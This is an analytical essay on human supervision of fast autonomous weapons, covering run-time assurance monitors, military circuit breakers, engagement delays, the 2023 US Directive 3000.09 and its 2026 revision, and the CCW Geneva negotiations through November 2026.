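People are sometimes too slow, distracted or out of contact to intervene. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Run-time assurance adds an automatic check while the system is operating. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common version with three parts. A complex controller normally runs the system and performs well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A much simpler controller can only keep the system out of danger. A monitor switches control between them.

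For an armed drone, the complex controller might be a neural network that searches for targets, and the simple one might be a program that turns the drone round and flies it home. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for the drone to turn before it leaves the permitted area. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and needs four seconds to turn covers about 110 metres in that time, so the monitor must switch at least that far from the edge.

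Run time assurance lets engineers concentrate their testing on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small parts of the system. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school of thought is to verify these parts thoroughly so that a system can be certified even if nobody can verify its main controller to current standards. The US Air Force already relies on the method in Auto GCAS, which steers fighters away from the ground. Hobbs, a researcher at AFRL, describes a newer approach that changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. A drone could then fly round a school and continue its mission instead of turning back.

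A monitor works best when it compares a number with a limit. It can check a drone's position, speed, time in the air and number of attacks, and whether two sensors agree. It cannot recognise surrender, because raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth do not amount to a measurement with a threshold. Recognising them takes software about as complex as the software under supervision. Engineers face this difficulty outside weapons too. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which describes an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, raises the question of whether monitors and backups can be simpler to verify than the learned component they check.

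A second recognition program could share the first one's blind spots, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

C-RAM divides its checks between software and a human operator. The software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, which Scharre considers more precise and reliable than human tracking. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre treats this as a model for other weapons, but a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes said the role "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". When rounds are seconds away, the no-fire zone is probably more dependable than the operator's check.

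### Military circuit breakers

A monitor watches one weapon, but some faults show up only across several weapons or a series of attacks. A military circuit breaker could respond to those faults. The one proposed by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law would measure the escalation of a whole conflict and would need a treaty, but an army could adopt narrower triggers by itself. The three below are examples.

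| Trigger | Fault it might reveal | Other possible cause | How an enemy could set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate far above the plan | Software is attacking false targets | A real attack is unusually heavy | Send many cheap drones |
| Friendly aircraft lost just after the weapon fires | The weapon is hitting its own side | Enemy fire hit them at the same moment | Attack friendly aircraft when the battery fires |
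| Sensors disagree about a target | One sensor is faulty | Fog or rain affects only one | Jam or deceive one sensor |

Every trigger can be activated in a situation where pausing would be the wrong response. The friendly-loss trigger can also fail to activate in the cases it was designed for. The Tornado's transponder had failed, so the software could not have counted it as a friendly loss until someone reported the aircraft missing.

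How much a breaker stops matters as much as what triggers it. Suppose a battery tracks 300 objects an hour and its sensors disagree by chance about 1% of them. A breaker that stopped the whole battery each time would do so three times an hour, and the crew would soon disable it. A breaker that held fire only on the disputed track would be much easier to tolerate. If a high firing rate trips the breaker, it could switch the weapon to human approval instead of stopping it, though that helps only if the crew has time to give approval.

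The pause also needs a rule for ending it. The local crew can end it fastest, but they may be under attack and see only the data that caused the problem. A distant headquarters may have a better overview, but jamming can cut it off. If the pause ends automatically after 30 seconds, the weapon resumes even if the fault persists. A sensible compromise is to let the local commander reset the breaker once and require a higher headquarters to approve a second reset, with a separate rule for when the link is lost.

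An enemy who learns what rate of fire triggers an automatic pause can plan around it. If a battery pauses after ten shots in a minute, ten cheap drones followed by a missile may be enough to destroy it. Secret or varying thresholds make this harder, but an enemy can discover them by sending drones and watching when the firing stops. Automatic pauses should therefore apply to weapons that attack distant targets, but not to the last line of defence.

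### Delay against a faster opponent

One objection to all these safeguards is that an enemy without them will win. NDU Press (2017) warned that US forces might meet adversaries willing to automate their attacks more completely to gain an advantage. Jensen and Sharp think states will certainly remove people from decisions if their survival depends on it. DiNapoli answers that the same logic would count against any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. That is a good reply to the claim that speed must always come first, but it doesn't show that a force can tolerate a particular delay.

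How much a delay matters depends on how much of the engagement it takes up. If a drone spends ten minutes searching for a parked launcher and six minutes flying to it, a five-second delay adds about 0.5% to the total time. Even a minute of review would rarely matter. Delay also matters little for buildings and other fixed targets, unless a launcher is about to fire. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 83 metres in five seconds and might disappear among buildings, but a drone can often follow it.

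Delay can be fatal against an incoming missile or grenade, and ARI would exempt those cases from its rule. It can also be fatal when two armed vehicles meet at close range. If each needs two seconds to aim and fire, a five-second minimum delay lets the enemy shoot five seconds earlier. ARI's rule would apply here, so the commander would need a waiver before the vehicles met.

ARI argues that US forces already cope with delays from slow links and buffered data. But those delays may make another five seconds harder to tolerate. To measure the disadvantage, an army would have to run exercises in which only one side has the delay. To measure the benefit, it would have to give ordinary crews a mixture of right and wrong recommendations under both defaults, with 3, 5, 10 and 20 seconds to answer. It could not get either figure from the driving studies.

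The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision. According to the paper, those constraints are now loosening, so the need for approval, veto and emergency stops is growing.

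## What governments require and what they disagree on

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so how closely a crew must supervise a fast weapon depends mostly on its government. The general law of war applies to every such weapon, but it doesn't set a minimum time for human review. The United States has published detailed rules for its forces, while states meeting in Geneva have spent more than ten years trying to agree on common ones.

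### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for US forces. Its central requirement is for designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Commanders can exercise this judgment before the engagement, when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision.

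A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". By that standard, the Ukrainian trial in which drones had up to three attempts at a target that did not try to fool them would not be enough.

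The directive also requires new tests when the software changes, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. These requirements conflict because testing slows updates. In Zaporizhzhia, each side adapted to the other within weeks, so an army that fully retests every update may send its crews into battle with software the enemy has already learned to deceive. If the army skips the tests, the weapon may behave in ways its crews have never seen.

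### Who reviews the weapon, and which weapons are exempt

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

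The main exemption from this review covers the fastest engagements. It applies to weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. Phalanx and Trophy appear to qualify. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements on testing, training and human judgement.

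The exemption makes sense for a gun that has to fire within seconds at something flying towards a ship. But like the exemption in ARI's five-second rule, it offers no protection when the weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The definition of supervision is also imprecise. Operators must be able to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive gives no figure for either the time or the damage. If a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fired on a friendly aircraft, its operator might be too late to save that aircraft but could stop the gun before it fired on another. Whether that is adequate supervision depends on whether losing one aircraft is an acceptable level of damage.

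The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and US law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as sharing little with the public about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders have little evidence of how strict the reviews are.

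### What changed in Washington in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop, the memorandum reverses several oversight requirements from the previous administration and tells the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline.

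It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In late July, Just Security treated the update as still to come. The defense secretary must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but does not have to tell the public. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to what US commanders must do, though a revision may have replaced parts of it.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing could weaken supervision even if the directive kept all its language on human judgement, because only tests on ordinary crews can show whether they can stop a weapon in time.

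Congress may set rules of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the legislation.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier can also set limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept any lawful military use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon held that the law and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to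 use a tool it had bought. A supplier's terms can keep a model out of a weapon, but they do little to help a supervisor during an engagement. They also do not affect guns such as Phalanx, which worked for decades without such models.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. Its approved mission, to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", does not mention supervision. Under the 2023 directive, its commander would still have to use each weapon as its designers and testers intended.

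Hegseth wants the command to have powers like those of a military service. With those powers, it might both test drones and use them in combat. Crews who found a dangerous fault could then get it fixed sooner, but the people in a hurry to use a weapon might also decide whether it was ready.

### The Geneva draft and the report that replaced it

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can adopt a text only if no state objects. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should:

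- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out alone
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without a person's involvement
- make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

These practical measures are largely the mission limits that the ICRC and SIPRI recommended in 2020. The draft said only that states "should" take them, while it banned any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

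States adopted a different text. In July 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated the first draft of the group's final report, according to a United Nations transcript. Peru urged delegates to keep the general balance of the draft, which Ireland called "a very solid draft final report", according to another transcript. On 4 September, with the report still unfinished, the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past midnight without officially missing its deadline. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, and called the final report "significantly watered down".

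A week later, delegates commented on the result at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" were gone. Other statements help identify those paragraphs.

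| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report, according to delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, "exercised directly or indirectly" (Italy) |
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | States should set them | Not among the gaps France listed; Panama missed practical guidance on control, which might include them |
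| Timely deactivation | States should ensure it, or build in a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Not among the gaps France listed; the same doubt applies |
| Weapons that change their own mission limits | States should prevent significant changes without a person | Limits on such changes are missing (France) |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Missing (France); more time needed (United States) |
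| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Missing (Panama) |

The delegates' statements leave it unclear whether the limits on duration, area and number of attacks survived, or in what form. This matters because those limits provide most of the control when a supervisor has no time to judge each attack. Losing the rule on weapons that change their own limits would also matter, because a commander who approves a 15-minute search needs to know that the software cannot extend it.

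### Which weapons the report covers

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained the definition to delegates shortly before the adoption, telling them that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." On that reading, a Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon whatever its crew's orders, and even when they have switched it to manual, because it can run the whole engagement alone.

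The US directive classifies weapons by their intended use. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the senior review, only if the Pentagon does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. A drone that could attack on its own, but that the Pentagon intended to use only with an operator's approval, might therefore count as autonomous in the Geneva talks but semi-autonomous under the US directive.

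The two texts agree more closely about approving targets as a group. Under the directive, an operator who picks a particular flight of enemy aircraft has selected the targets, but one who picks a type of aircraft has not. The chair made nearly the same distinction, between a formation that people have identified and a category within which the weapon chooses. If 20 missiles approach a ship and the supervisor approves fire at those 20 tracks, a person has chosen the targets, but if the supervisor approves fire at anything fast on that bearing, the weapon chooses them. Neither definition requires the supervisor to have checked every track, so a friendly jet among the 20 would count as a target that a person had selected.

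### When human control has to happen

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked the group the central question about fast weapons, which is whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Always requiring direct control would make many automatic defences unlawful in the last seconds of an attack, but if control beforehand were always enough, a commander could approve a search over a town without monitoring it afterwards.

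Among the sceptical governments, Turkey stated its position most clearly. Just before the report was adopted, it said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text created no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. Russia has a point about allowing different methods of control. An operator may have five minutes to review a strike on a parked launcher, but there is no time for that when a missile is ten seconds away, so a treaty should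 not prescribe the same method for both.

If every state chooses its own form of control, a state can call almost any arrangement control, even one in which a person switched the weapon on hours earlier. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. This concern is strongest where opposing forces patrol close to each other in peacetime, because neither can predict how the other's weapons will respond. Incompatible rules also contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen.

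The ICRC and the states that want a treaty do not necessarily demand that a person approve every shot. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that target people, not missile defences. Its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urges states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The ICRC's and Turkey's positions on missile defence at sea may be compatible in practice, but they are much further apart on weapons that target soldiers and on whether any limit should be legally binding.

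The United States praised the September report for explaining how control relates to human judgement. It wanted several more years of work, with separate groups for technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. In these statements, neither country specified how much time a supervisor should have or what the supervisor should be able to stop.

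### The November conference

The UN secretary-general had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The CCW's review conference in November was the last realistic chance to start negotiating one, but it failed to agree on a mandate. Citing the *Guardian*, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a treaty within a year. An all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections.

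The experts will work on an instrument until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). They must again proceed by consensus. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) stresses how little the 128 parties could agree on.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well as Russia. This is consistent with Al-Monitor's (2026) report in March that both countries opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Under consensus, a single state can block agreement, so the result is weak evidence of how hard each country resisted.

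About 100 states support a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and the *Guardian* reported more than 100. Those states could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants negotiations but prefers to keep them in the CCW because it fears that splitting the talks between forums would deepen divisions. India prefers the CCW because it includes major military powers. A treaty without those powers might put pressure on them, but it would not bind some of the forces most likely to use fast autonomous weapons. A text that those powers accept in 2028 may be much weaker.

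### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China have also discussed the subject directly. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help the two governments interpret a clash between their drones afterwards, but it could not stop a clash that lasts 20 seconds.

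Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

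A spoken promise of this kind may still help, because each side can publicly hold the other to it, but it is too vague to guide a crew. A person who switches on an automatic gun and a person who approves each shot are both, in a sense, involved in the decision. Without a written definition, both governments could claim to keep the promise while choosing opposite defaults.

### What these rules settle when seconds count

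Neither the US directive nor the December draft would require a person to approve firing at a supersonic missile coming over the horizon. Both deal more with how commanders prepare and limit a weapon than with what a supervisor does during an engagement.

| Question | US directive (2023) | CCW draft (December 2025) | What commanders still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | No | Whether to use an approval or a veto default |
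| How long must a supervisor have? | No minimum | No minimum | Whether to add a pause before firing |
| How long and how far may the weapon act alone? | Within the intended time and area | States should limit both, as well as targets and number of attacks | The actual figures |
| Can someone stop it? | Clear procedures for switching it off | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | When to stop it |
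| What happens if the link fails? | No specific rule, but designers must limit the consequences of jamming | No specific rule | Whether it aborts, waits or continues |

The last row matters most in a contested environment. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from a vehicle could continue its attack under either text if the attack stayed within its limits and was otherwise lawful. The draft's wording on deactivation would even allow a weapon that nobody can switch off, as long as it can destroy or disable itself.

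The rules constrain the drones searching farmland for rocket launchers more than they constrain the ship. In US service, such drones would need both senior reviews unless the Pentagon waived them. Their commander would have to limit the search's time and area, and the draft would add a cap on the number of attacks. But neither text gives figures for these limits. A commander could let the drones search for 15 minutes or an hour without clearly breaking either set of rules, although the hour-long search exposed more than twice as many civilian vehicles in the earlier example.
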